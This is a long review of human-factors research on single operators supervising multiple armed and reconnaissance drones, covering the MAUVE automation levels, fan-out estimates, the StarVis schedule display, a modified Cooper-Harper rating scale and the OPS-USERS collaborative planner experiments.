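The observers also noticed that many passive and active operators planned their time from the timeline and rarely checked the map. Some flew drones through threat areas. Others saw a firing period coming up on the timeline and tried to fire, then found that the drone was circling a different target. Manual operators looked back and forth between the screens, because their table gave clock times and the mission clock was next to the map. This was less convenient, but it kept the map in view, which may partly explain why they did about as well overall as passive operators.

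Mitchell and colleagues thought the passive level probably offered the best balance. They judged its users' performance to be at least moderate throughout, and these users destroyed as few targets by mistake as operators at the active level did.

### Mistaken destruction of targets

During each mission, commanders withdrew some targets from the strike orders. A red message appeared in the chat window with an alert sound, and the operator then had to prevent the attack. This nominally happened twice in the slow mission and three times in the fast one. Across all 24 missions, operators destroyed eight targets they should have spared, seven of them in the fast mission.

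Manual operators made the most mistaken attacks, followed by super active operators, but the difference between levels was far from significant. The executive summary of the 2005 report mentions these errors only for the veto level, but the experiment does not show that management by exception causes more of them than requiring the operator to order every shot.

Super active operators made these errors by failing to stop the software in time, while manual operators made them by ordering the attack. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that manual operators kept up with the work by scanning the screens in a fixed pattern, much as pilots learn to do. They think this scanning became so automatic that concentrating on it made mistaken attacks more likely. They also mention high workload as a possible cause, because an order to call off an attack usually came only shortly before the target's time slot.

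The low counts at the active level may also be partly due to delays, since operators at that level fell behind schedule the most. Operators could destroy a withdrawn target only if they had brought a drone to it at the right time, so those running late would have had fewer chances to make this mistake.

Super active operators correctly cancelled arming or firing thirteen times. They used the veto box for only five of these and otherwise removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that operators understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes. They also suggest automation bias, because operators readily changed routes, which they saw as their own job, but seemed reluctant to interfere with arming and firing, which they saw as the software's. Both interpretations could be true of the same people on different occasions,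 but there were too few errors to tell how often each happened.

A mistaken attack lost the operator 45 points, the average value of a target, so destroying one extra target could make up for it. Commanders would be unlikely to accept that exchange if the withdrawn target were a friendly unit. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that bombing the wrong target is probably much worse than missing one. The super active level's high score is therefore a poor argument for letting software fire unless the operator vetoes the attack. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for weapons, despite its better overall performance, and more appropriate for reconnaissance.

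### Did the predictions make operators plan too far ahead?

Mitchell and colleagues had expected the active level to do well. They attribute its poor results to the highlighted periods of overload. They argue that operators who saw clashes up to fifteen minutes ahead tried to repair the schedule of all four drones and neglected what the drones needed in the next minute or two.

The number of delay requests gives this some support. These are the averages per mission in Cummings and Mitchell's article.

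| Tempo | Manual | Passive | Active | Super active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | 5 | 16 | 27 | 12 |

The active level added predictions and recommendations to the timeline used at the passive level. Operators at the two levels made equal numbers of requests in the slow mission, but those at the active level made many more in the fast one, and their performance suffered. Their drones also waited longer for attention, mostly late in the fast mission, when several difficult changes happened at once.

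Cummings and colleagues describe how the display could have led to this. It gave a clash fifteen minutes away the same emphasis as one five minutes away, although predictions that far ahead were much less reliable. It also did not show how a delay would affect the drone's later targets. Late arrivals stood out less on the screen than clashes, although they were more serious because a late drone would certainly miss its target. An operator might therefore delay a target to remove a clash, fail to see that the drone would now be late for its next target, and have to request another delay a few minutes later.

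However, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the highlighting and the recommendations, since active operators got both. The recommendations were to request delays, and some operators may simply have followed them without trying to improve the whole schedule.

The timing of the requests also fits the explanation poorly. Mitchell and colleagues report that operators often kept asking until the last possible moment, and that immediate needs drove most of the requests. Someone trying to optimize the distant schedule would ask early and usually succeed. The share of requests approved did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.623). At least some of the 27 requests were probably attempts to rescue a drone that was already late, so a high number of requests could be partly a result of poor performance rather than its cause.

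Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that operators overestimated their chances of a late approval. This is plausible for a single request, but operators could ask repeatedly. If the simulator applied its formula to each request independently, an operator who asked every five seconds from two minutes before the deadline would get at least one approval about 96% of the time. Repeated requests were therefore a good way to save one target, but operators were wrong to give one target that much attention while three other drones also needed it.

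Most likely, an operator planning ahead delayed a drone early on, which made it late, and the operator later had to save its next target. Testing this would require a record of the purpose and time of each request. It would also help to give some people the highlighting without the advice. The researchers thought the active level's results were more likely than the others to be specific to their design, and they replaced the highlighting with a dashed outline when they redesigned the schedule display.

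### Fan-out with and without waiting

The experiment also gave the researchers data for estimating how many drones one person could supervise. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out, and the usual formula is

FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Here NT is neglect time, the time a vehicle can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and IT is interaction time, the time the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator can attend to NT ÷ IT others. The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent, and that the operator attends to each one as soon as it needs help.

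In practice vehicles wait, and Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three reasons:

- **Interaction wait:** the operator is already dealing with the vehicle but has not yet solved its problem.
- **Queue wait:** the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- **Lost-awareness wait:** the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs anything.

Interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so the revised formula adds only the other two:

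FO = NT ÷ (IT + queue wait + lost-awareness wait) + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 180 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds, including 10 seconds of interaction wait. The original formula gives 180 ÷ 30 + 1, or 7 drones. Now suppose each drone that needs help also spends an average of 6 seconds in the queue and 24 seconds unnoticed. The revised formula gives 180 ÷ 60 + 1, or 4 drones. Eliminating the queue would raise this only to 4.3, while eliminating the unnoticed time would raise it to 6.

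These numbers are invented, but the experiment had a similar imbalance. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell report average waits per mission of 82 seconds for interaction, 35 for the queue and 264 for lost awareness. Lost awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the slow mission and 72% in the fast one. When they included waiting in the formula for the fast mission, the estimated number of drones fell by 36% at the super active level and by up to 67% at the others.

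### Why lost awareness dominated

Interaction and queue waits happened more often, but they were short. An operator will usually finish with one drone soon and can then turn to another that they know is waiting. A drone that the operator has forgotten may wait until something draws attention to it. Lost-awareness waiting ranged from 10 seconds in one mission to 831 seconds in another, so a few long lapses could account for much of the average.

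Two operators in the fast mission illustrate how such waits build up. The first became confused about a drone's route, tried several wrong ones and gave up on its remaining targets. That drone circled for over seven minutes, but the operator followed the plan closely with two of the other drones. The second operator left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, then tried to catch up with all four and missed targets with several of them. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that overloaded operators do better if they temporarily concentrate on fewer drones. This is sensible advice, but an operator in a real strike might not be free to abandon a drone's targets.

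The first operator's behaviour also suggests that some of the waiting attributed to lost awareness may have been a choice about priorities. The 2005 report counted a wait as lost awareness if the operator was not dealing with that drone and did not turn to it promptly after finishing with another. Waits by a drone that the operator had deliberately given up on would probably be counted this way, even though the operator knew exactly where it was. Cummings and Mitchell's 2008 paper uses a narrower definition, which also requires that the operator was doing nothing else, but it reports the same kind of totals.

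The waiting time also included fixed penalties of 30 seconds for every missed target and 45 seconds for every missed damage assessment. These penalties help explain the very strong negative correlation between waiting due to lost awareness and performance scores (r = −0.89), since missing a target could worsen both.

Mitchell and colleagues expect that more training and a better display would reduce lost-awareness waiting but still leave it the largest part. They infer that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has an upper limit, however autonomous the vehicles are. In the example above, even if interaction and queueing took no time, the 24 unnoticed seconds would limit the operator to 180 ÷ 24 + 1, or about eight drones.

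That limit can rise with autonomy, because more autonomous drones can usually go longer without help. If the neglect time doubled to 360 seconds and nothing else changed, the limit would rise to sixteen. But an operator who rarely deals with a drone may take longer to notice when it needs help, which would cancel some of the gain. An experiment that always used four drones could not show whether autonomy increases the neglect time faster than it increases this delay.

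The same restriction makes the revised formula hard to use for forecasting. Waiting depends on how many drones the operator has, so lapses measured with four drones will not be the same with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper bound, not as a prediction of how many drones a person could manage. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme later developed a method for predicting how changes to the team or the system would affect overall performance (*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, 2009).

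In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) estimate that one operator can best control two to four armed drones when fuel, missed targets and mission delays are also taken into account. Performance falls significantly beyond about five. They also reviewed simulations in which one person handled eight to twelve vehicles, but the eight were search munitions and the twelve were cruise missiles. These flew and navigated themselves on one-way trips, and the operator only had to give them goals.

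## StarVis: testing a schedule change before making it

In the MAUVE experiment, the timeline that showed predicted overloads recommended delays without showing how they would affect a drone's later targets. *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006) describes StarVis, a display that shows these effects before the operator asks for a delay.

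StarVis was tested in the same simulator. The operator ordered every shot, and the software no longer recommended delays. A small bar above the request button now rated the chance of approval as low for targets due within five minutes, medium for five to ten minutes, and high for ten to fifteen minutes.

### Schedule problems as a shape

StarVis is a configural display, a graphic that combines several quantities into one shape. Each drone has its own, which starts as a grey rectangle. When the software finds a problem in the drone's next fifteen minutes, a grey triangle grows out of the rectangle. Triangles on the left half show late arrivals, and those on the right half show conflicts, where two drones' time slots overlap. Triangles for high-priority targets appear at the top, those for medium-priority targets at the side, and those for low-priority targets at the bottom. A triangle is taller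 when more targets have the problem.

A plain rectangle means the drone has no schedule problems, and the drone with the most problems has the largest star. Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, argue that people can see this almost effortlessly, whereas a table or timeline makes them remember and combine separate facts. But the star's size can mislead, because late arrivals add about as much to it as conflicts do, even though they are more serious, so the operator still has to check which side the triangles are on.

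A list beside each star shows the targets with problems, each with a checkbox. Ticking a box makes a what-if query, and the star then shows what would happen if the operator requested a delay for that target and got it. New problems appear as yellow triangles. An existing problem that would remain turns half grey and half yellow, and one that the delay would remove stays grey. These are only possible outcomes, because the operator learns the length of a delay only after it is approved.

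### A query for two drones

Suppose two drones have the following schedules, in minutes and seconds on the mission clock. The numbers are invented.

| Drone | Target | Time slot | Flight to next target | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, medium priority | 10:00 to 10:30 | 3 min 45 s | C, high priority, 14:00 to 14:30 |
| 2 | B, low priority | 10:10 to 10:40 | 4 min | D, medium priority, 18:00 to 18:30 |

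The slots for A and B overlap by twenty seconds, so both stars have a triangle on the right. In this example, an approved delay moves a slot one minute later.

The operator first ticks A. The conflict triangle on drone 1's star stays grey, because the delay would remove the overlap, but a yellow triangle appears at the top left. The delayed slot for A would open at 11:00, so drone 1 would reach C at 14:45 at the earliest, fifteen seconds after the slot for C closes. The operator then ticks B. The conflict triangle on drone 2's star stays grey and no yellow triangle appears, because drone 2 would still reach D more than two minutes early. The operator can see that delaying B is better without adding up any flight times.

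### Local and quasi-global versions

The example uses the local version of StarVis, in which a query changes only the star of the drone that would be delayed. The operator can tick one target for each drone, so the results for A and B stay on the screen side by side.

In the quasi-global version, a single list contains the problem targets of all four drones, and each tick can change all four stars. The operator can tick several targets, but the stars then show the combined result of those delays. Ticking both A and B would show the same conflict a minute later, plus the late arrival at C. To compare delaying A with delaying B, the operator has to tick A, remember the result, untick it and tick B. The order of the requests can also affect the final schedule. The researchers called this version "quasi-global" because it covers all the drones but does not work out how to fix the whole schedule.

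Suppose a third drone has a target, E, from 11:35 to 12:05. Delaying B would create a new overlap with E. The local version would show this on drone 2's star, where the conflict triangle would turn half yellow because B would still be in a conflict. The quasi-global version would also add a yellow triangle to drone 3's star. The added triangle would show the operator which other drone is involved, but it would not represent an additional problem.

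The same is true of any single delay in this simulator. The drones fly independently, so a delay can make only the delayed drone late, and any new conflict must include the target that moved. The local version therefore leaves out very little. The quasi-global version also turns unrelated problems on the other drones half yellow because they would remain, so much of the colour that appears after a tick marks problems that the delay would not change.

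### The experiment

Fifteen people took part, eleven men and four women aged 20 to 31. They were students and young professionals in technical fields, and none had military experience. Five used the timeline alone, five also had the local version of StarVis, and five had the quasi-global version. All fifteen had the same training and flew the same slow and fast missions as the participants in the first MAUVE experiment.

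The researchers scored performance with and without a five-point penalty for each delay request. The table gives the p-values that Brzezinski and Cummings report for each pair of displays.

| Measure | Local and timeline | Local and quasi-global | Quasi-global and timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without penalty | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Score with penalty | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.903 |
| Awareness | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.775 |
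| Self-rated workload | 0.142 | 0.052 | 0.834 |

Operators with the local version had better scores and higher awareness than the other two groups. Those with the quasi-global version did no better than those with only a timeline. The differences in awareness appeared mainly in the fast mission, where awareness dropped sharply in the other two groups but not significantly in the local group.

The researchers measured awareness with the scale from the first MAUVE experiment, which overlaps with performance. The two measures were strongly correlated (r = 0.828), so the awareness result adds limited evidence beyond the performance result.

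The evidence on workload is weaker. Cummings and Brzezinski write that operators with the local version reported less workload, but the difference from the quasi-global group narrowly missed significance, and the difference from the timeline group was not close to significant. Response times to chat questions did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.631). The experiment gives no sign that StarVis added workload, but with only five operators per group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

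No operator with the local version fired on a target they had orders to spare. Operators in the other two groups did so a few times, most often with the quasi-global version, but these errors were too rare for the difference to be significant.

### Which problems the better operators fixed

Operators who prevented more late arrivals tended to score higher (r = 0.553). The researchers believe that the local version encouraged this strategy, but the evidence is mixed. The correlation was about as strong with only a timeline (r = 0.715) as with the local version (r = 0.721), and it was close to zero with the quasi-global version (r = 0.102). The quasi-global version may have disrupted a strategy that operators would otherwise have found themselves. However, each group's correlation is based on two missions from each of five people.

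Operators who requested more delays had lower scores (r = −0.550). Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because the researchers used the version of the score that deducted points for every request. Cummings and Brzezinski list fewer requests among the benefits of the local version, although their test found no significant difference between the displays. Both StarVis groups made more requests in the fast mission than in the slow one, while the timeline group made fewer. The researchers suggest that operators with only a timeline missed some problems.

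### Why more information about the future might hurt

*StarVis*, Brzezinski's 2008 master's thesis, suggests that information overload probably explains the poor results of the quasi-global version. One tick could change four stars, and the operator had to check them all to judge a single delay. Meanwhile, drones were arriving at targets and waiting for orders. An operator with the local version could make a good enough decision quickly and go back to the drones.

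The amount of information cannot be the whole explanation, because an even simpler display also did worse than the local version of StarVis. This display, BarVis, also used the local approach, but it was a bar chart that left out conflicts because late arrivals mattered most. *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (Brzezinski, Seybold and Cummings, 2007) found that StarVis gave better performance and lower self-rated workload than BarVis, although BarVis users performed consistently at both tempos. The information about conflicts was apparently useful, even though one participant in the earlier experiment had written that it had "no influence on my planning".

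I think a better explanation is how hard the information was to use.

The two versions differed both in how many drones a query covered and in whether the operator could compare two options side by side. Cummings and colleagues report that operators with the quasi-global version switched boxes on and off 18.2 times on average, compared with 8.7 for the local version, which suggests that the quasi-global operators were struggling to compare options. The experiment did not include a display that covered all four drones and showed two options side by side, which would have helped separate the effects of the two differences.

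Differences between the people in each group may also have contributed. The two versions show identical stars until the operator ticks a box, so the displays could produce different results almost only through the what-if queries. Yet the best performer, who had the local version, hardly used it and commented, "I did the same things it did in my head." The significance tests allow for ordinary variation between people, but one unusually able person can strongly affect a group of five. Giving some people the stars without the queries would also have helped show whether the shape alone improved performance.

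### More time, trained crews and cooperating drones

With more time, operators could check all four stars before deciding. The small differences in awareness in the slow mission suggest this would help. But tempo did not significantly change the display's effect on scores, so the slow mission did not clearly remove the local version's advantage.

Training might matter more, because most participants found StarVis hard to understand and needed more explanation than the written material provided. Practised crews might read four stars as easily as these participants read one. They might also plan in their heads, as the top scorer did, and gain little from either version.

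The local version's advantage probably also depends on the drones being independent. If one drone must photograph a target after another strikes it, delaying the strike can ruin the photographing drone's schedule, and a display limited to the striking drone would not show this. Cummings and Brzezinski leave open how such displays would work with cooperating vehicles. Cummings and colleagues warn that a display built around a mental shortcut can lead to poor decisions when the shortcut's assumptions do not hold.

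On aircraft carriers, vehicles affect each other's schedules because they share catapults and a landing strip. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a planning aid for carrier decks that combines local and global views. It shows each aircraft's current and proposed schedules, along with a timeline for the catapults and landing strip. A diamond made of four triangles shows whether the proposed plan would help or harm aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles. The researchers had not yet run a full usability study, so it is unclear whether operators could use the two views together under pressure.

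Thirty simulated trials per method in each scenario compared an optimising algorithm with rules of thumb drawn from interviews with Navy personnel. When a catapult failed during a launch, the rules of thumb produced shorter missions. The algorithm had treated catapults briefly blocked by crew members as permanently out of action. When two aircraft with faults had to land on the single strip, the algorithm did better. Planning across the whole schedule may therefore be worth the effort when vehicles compete for a scarce resource, provided the software represents conditions on deck accurately.

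### The Modified Cooper-Harper display scale

Experiments like these are slow, and designers may want to find faults in a display earlier. *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (Donmez, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2008) adapts a scale that test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Immediately after using a display, operators answer up to three questions: whether they can complete the mission safely, whether the display helps them do so, and whether it supports replanning. The first "no" leads to a short list of faults, and the fault the operator picks determines the rating. Ratings run from 1 (excellent) to 10 (critical information is missing or takes too long to find).

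A rating of 4, for example, means that the display does not offer several options, predict the consequences of a decision or convey uncertainty. That describes much of what was wrong with the MAUVE timeline that recommended delays. A rating of 9 means that the controls are confusing. Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, in a 2010 paper with the same title, illustrate this with the 2006 crash of a Predator B drone in Arizona. The pilot and the payload operator had nearly identical consoles, but the same levers controlled airspeed on one and the camera on the other. The drone crashed after the two swapped seats and the pilot forgot to match the settings.

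The ratings are better treated as labels for faults than as quantities. If half of a group chose 3 and the other half chose 9, the average would be 6, the rating for a failure to bring related information together, even though nobody had reported that fault.

Sixty MIT students tried the scale on two displays other than StarVis, one for a single drone and one for four ground robots. Of the 57 who found faults, 49 said the scale had helped, and 18 said they could not have recognised the faults without it. However, 43% of all participants found some of the language too technical.

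Participants who misused the display more often also rated it worse. Of the 44 with few or no misuses, nine called the display acceptable, while none of the other 16 did. Donmez and colleagues take this as evidence that the scale is valid. But this compares participants with each other, and ratings did not differ significantly between the two displays. People who struggle with a display may like it less, so the result does not show that the scale distinguishes good displays from bad ones.

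Operators can also report only the faults they notice, and they may misjudge what helps them. The top scorer in the StarVis experiment found the display of little use, and another participant dismissed the conflict information that later proved worth keeping. Donmez and colleagues recommend combining the scale with objective measures and asking operators for written comments, because 60% of their participants found faults that their chosen rating did not cover.

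## OPS-USERS: approving plans for a mixed team of vehicles

In the StarVis experiment, each drone had its own targets, so an operator could judge a delay by looking mainly at one drone. The vehicles in OPS-USERS divide a shared list of tasks among themselves, so changing the list can alter what all of them do. Cummings, How and colleagues describe the system in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* and compare operators who revised its plans with one who accepted every plan as proposed.

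OPS-USERS stands for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where "UxVs" are uncrewed vehicles of any type. The intended user is someone moving through the field with only a laptop. The experiments were simulated, but Clare notes that the same displays have also been used to control small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

### How the vehicles divide the work

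The two search drones, the boat and the armed drone look for an unknown number of moving targets, keep track of those that are hostile or unidentified, and destroy the hostile ones. The software starts with a map of the terrain but no information about where the targets are.

The vehicles perform four kinds of task. A search task sends a vehicle to look over an area, and a track task sends one back to a target the team has already found. A neutralize task sends the armed drone to a hostile target. A refuel task brings a vehicle back to base before its fuel runs out. For tracking, the software estimates how quickly the target's position is becoming uncertain and schedules another visit, because following a target continuously would leave the vehicles no time for anything else. If the uncertainty grows too large, the target counts as lost and the vehicles have to find it again.

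The vehicles divide the tasks by bidding. Each vehicle bids the amount that a task would add to its own plan's score. Suppose the fixed-wing drone's plan scores 40 points and would score 48 with an extra search task, while the rotary-wing drone's plan would go from 52 to 57. The bids are 8 and 5, so the fixed-wing drone gets the task, even though the other drone's plan has the higher total. A vehicle that loses a task adjusts its plan and bids again, and this continues until no two vehicles hold the same task. Each vehicle ends up with a sequence of tasks, not just its next one. For four vehicles and ten tasks, the process took less than a second.

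A vehicle with spare time can search on its own. The software divides the map into cells and gives each a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle looks at part of a cell without finding anything new, the probability changes as follows:

new probability = old probability × (1 − share of the cell observed)

If a cell starts at 40% and a vehicle sees three quarters of it, the probability falls to 10%. It can rise again because targets move between cells. Grey areas on the operator's map show this uncertainty.

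Each vehicle chooses the path with the highest total probability of finding something. It plans only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. A vehicle can therefore keep searching nearby cells while a large area on the far side of the map goes unvisited. The designers relied on the operator to correct this by creating search tasks in neglected areas.

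### Two approval gates

The operator makes some decisions, approves others and leaves the rest to the vehicles.

| Decision | Who makes it | Does the operator have to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Routes, refuelling and return visits to targets | Vehicles | No |
| Which vehicle does which task | Vehicles, by bidding | No |
| Extra areas to search | Operator, if they wish | Only as part of the task list |
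| A target's identity and priority | Operator | Not applicable |
| Which tasks are on the list | Automated planner proposes | Yes |
| Weapon release | Armed drone gets into position | Yes |

The first approval gate is for the task list. A planner at the ground station works out which tasks the team can carry out and proposes a new list, but the vehicles receive it only after the operator agrees. This management by consent applies only to the task list. The operator does not approve which vehicle does each task, and the vehicles can later swap tasks without the operator's approval.

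Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) explain in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that when an operator ignores a proposed list, the vehicles continue with the last plan the operator approved. New tasks have to wait, so if the operator has just identified a hostile target, the vehicles may not be assigned to track or attack it until the next replan. A late approval is therefore less dangerous than it would be if the vehicles stopped, but the team can still lose a target because of the delay.

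The second approval gate is for weapons. The operator must locate the target in the launch window before approving the attack. The same operator labelled the target hostile earlier in the mission, so this gate gives them a second look at their own decision, not an independent check. An operator who was already confident about the label may not look very hard again.

The launch window also offered too few choices. Clare reports that an operator could only approve the attack or cancel it, and that cancelling changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. In one of Clare's missions, the rules of engagement prohibited attacks for the first ten minutes. All ten operators who used the planner with fixed priorities cancelled at least one launch, and nine cancelled two or more. Many then failed to change the labels back once the rules allowed attacks. Clare blamed the design and the training,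 and excluded that group's results on destroying targets in that mission.

These operators had followed their orders, but the window had no way to record both that a target was hostile and that they could not attack it yet. Their refusals removed correct information from the map.

### The map and the schedule comparison tool

The operator works mostly on the map, which has icons for vehicles, targets and search tasks. To create a search task, the operator right-clicks an area, then sets a priority and a time window for a vehicle to go there. A timeline below the map shows each vehicle's next five minutes, with blue bars for tasks, green bars for refuelling and blank space for travel or waiting. The chat window carries permission to fire, changes in priority and questions from the command centre.

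A performance plot in the lower left corner compares the planner's predicted score with the team's actual score. If the actual score falls behind, the operator has a reason to look for a better plan. But both scores come from the planner's own formula, so the plot cannot show whether that formula is wrong for the mission.

The replan button is next to the plot. In the version that Cummings and colleagues describe, it flashes when a new schedule scores ten percent better than the current one. The threshold is five percent in Clare's version. The operator can press the button at any time.

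Pressing it opens the schedule comparison tool, which has three shapes at the top. The grey shape on the left is the current schedule, and the green one on the right is the planner's proposal. The blue one in the middle is the working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal and updates as the operator tries changes. The upper part of each shape is a grid that fills with colour according to how much of the area the vehicles should search. Below it, three bars show the shares of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks in the schedule. This is a configural display like StarVis, but more colour means a better plan, whereas a larger StarVis shape meant more problems.

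A large triangle labelled "assign" sits below the shapes, surrounded by the tasks not in the schedule. The operator makes a what-if query by dragging one of these tasks into the triangle. The planner tries to build a new schedule that includes the task, and the blue shape changes to show the result. The vehicles receive nothing until the operator accepts either the working schedule or the proposal. The operator can also cancel and keep the current schedule.

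The researchers had a laptop user in mind, so they used a single screen for the experiment, and operators had to switch between the map and the tool. Operators could not watch the vehicles while reviewing a schedule. A control station with enough room can show the map and the tool together.

### One query that succeeds and one that fails

Suppose the planner proposes a schedule with eight of ten possible tasks. One of the two it leaves out is K, a medium-priority search task that the operator has just created in the north-east corner because no vehicle has been there. The planner omitted it because the long flight would prevent the fixed-wing drone from doing two low-priority tasks, which together score more than K. These numbers, and those in the second query, are invented.

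The operator drags K into the triangle. The planner now has to find room for it, and the two low-priority tasks pop out.

| Priority | Possible tasks | In the proposal | In the working schedule after the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The blue shape's medium bar is now full, and its low bar has shrunk from three quarters to one quarter. The grid has more colour because the drone will fly over unsearched ground. The operator can quickly see what the change gains and loses, but the shape does not show whether the gain is worth the loss. An operator who suspects that hostile targets are hiding in the north-east accepts the working schedule. The vehicles then bid for the tasks on the new list.

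The operator next tries another search task, L, at an inland site that a vehicle should reach within three minutes. The boat cannot go there, and the rotary-wing drone is four minutes away. The fixed-wing drone could arrive in a minute and a half, but it would then need half a minute to search and two minutes to return to base, for a total of four minutes of flying. It has fuel for only three and a half. The planner treats refuelling as a fixed requirement, so it cannot assign L to any vehicle, and the task pops back out of the triangle.

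The operator sees that the query has failed but not why. The cause could be time, fuel or a conflict with higher-priority tasks, and each calls for a different response. In this case, giving L a later deadline would help because the rotary-wing drone could then get there in time, but raising L's priority would not. The map is out of sight, so the operator must leave the tool to check where the drones are. The operator will therefore probably make a series of guesses, each of which lengthens the review.

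Participants in Clare's experiment suggested that the system explain why it could not assign a task. Clare recommended adding such explanations, and Ruff and Calhoun made a similar recommendation after the Air Force experiments. When a what-if query fails without an explanation, the operator learns about one schedule but very little about the planner.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In the first main experiment with this system, 31 people each flew three ten-minute missions after about half an hour of training. The planner can usually find a theoretically better schedule every ten seconds. The researchers held these schedules back and prompted the operator every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 in another and every 120 in the third, give or take about five seconds. The order varied between participants. The researchers told operators to evaluate the new plan at each prompt, but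 operators could ignore a prompt or replan in between.

Replanning here means opening the tool and comparing the new plan with the current one, whether or not the operator accepts the new plan. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning can cause high workload and thereby worsen the whole system's performance.

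A simple calculation shows why. If the operator answers every prompt, then

share of time spent reviewing = length of a review ÷ time between prompts

Suppose a review takes ten seconds, which is enough to compare the shapes and perhaps try one query.

| Time between prompts | Reviews in ten minutes | Share of time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 | 33% |
| 45 seconds | about 13 | 22% |
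| 120 seconds | 5 | 8% |

This does not include the time spent identifying targets, answering messages and approving weapons. If a few failed queries lengthened each review to 20 seconds, prompts every 30 seconds would take up 67% of the mission. An operator with a single screen could not see the map during that time. The approval gate is meant to keep the operator informed about the mission, but reviewing schedules this often would leave only a third of the mission for everything else.

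### Who followed the prompts

Only nine of the 31 participants consistently replanned when prompted. The researchers identified this group through statistical clustering and called them consenters. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The term "consenters" referred only to the timing of replanning; these participants still changed about a third of the schedules they were offered.

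The consenters performed significantly better than the others, and Clare and colleagues add that people who worked with the planner also had lower workload than those who ignored its requests. Many of those who ignored the requests still used the tool, which explains their higher workload. According to the 2010 article by Cummings and colleagues, the harm came from operators who disregarded the planner's requests and also imposed rapid replans of their own. These operators spent more time on schedules and made the vehicles less effective.

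This makes it hard to say what helped the consenters. They may have benefited from looking at plans when the planner had a new one, or simply from replanning less often. It is also possible that people opened the tool more often because their missions were already going badly. The researchers did not assign anyone to follow or ignore the prompts, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Locking the tool between prompts for half of the participants would have helped to do so.

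The consenters also played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles, and such attitudes were associated with poor performance. But Clare cites the same experiment as showing no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience. With so few people in each category, neither statement is a sound basis for choosing crews.

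About 70% of the participants did not work at the pace the system set, despite instructions to do so. Clare and colleagues report that operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds, the longest interval, before replanning again, perhaps because they were bored. Designers therefore cannot assume that limiting the number of prompts will limit the amount of replanning.

In surveys after each mission, about 35% of participants also expressed frustration with the planner, and some did not always understand what it was doing. Clare quotes one who wrote that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do" and another who complained that the algorithm "does its own thing most of the time". The planner's formula favoured schedules with many tasks, weighted by priority, and little time lost between them. Operators could force single tasks into a schedule but could not change the formula,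 so they might have to make the same correction at every prompt. In later experiments, the researchers let operators adjust the planner's priorities and the rate of prompts.

### The operator who always agreed

To examine what people had contributed to the team's performance, the researchers then set a baseline by having one person play an obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This operator never created a search task, but opened the tool at every prompt and accepted the proposal unchanged, usually responding within half a second.

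Cummings and colleagues compared these missions with those of the nine consenters, whom they now called collaborators. On average, the collaborators changed about 30% of the planner's schedules.

| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator | p |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more | below 0.001 |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more | below 0.001 |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement | not given |
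| Hostile targets neutralized | No difference | 0.974 |

The collaborators found at least 20% more targets at every interval. Their advantage in area searched was clear at 30 and 45 seconds but disappeared at 120 seconds (p = 0.411). This happened because the obedient operator's team covered more ground as the time between prompts increased, not because the collaborators got worse.

Cummings and colleagues give a plausible reason. Vehicles search when they have no other task, and tasks such as tracking have to wait for the next replan, so longer gaps between replans leave more time to search. The rate of approval thus changed what the vehicles did, even when the operator only approved plans. The same explanation implies that prompts every 30 seconds were bad for both teams. The collaborators searched significantly less area at 30 seconds than at 120 (p = 0.002) and found fewer targets (p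 = 0.046), but did about as well at 45 seconds as at 120.

The collaborators still found more targets at 120 seconds, although they covered no more ground. The researchers suggest that people were better at judging both where to look and when to return to an area. This fits how the planner works. A target can move into an area that a vehicle has already searched, and although the planner's probability map allows for such movement, a vehicle that plans only four waypoints ahead may not go back in time.

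The automation already tracked targets between 79% and 99% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Tracking also requires quick, precise calculation about several moving objects, which people do poorly.

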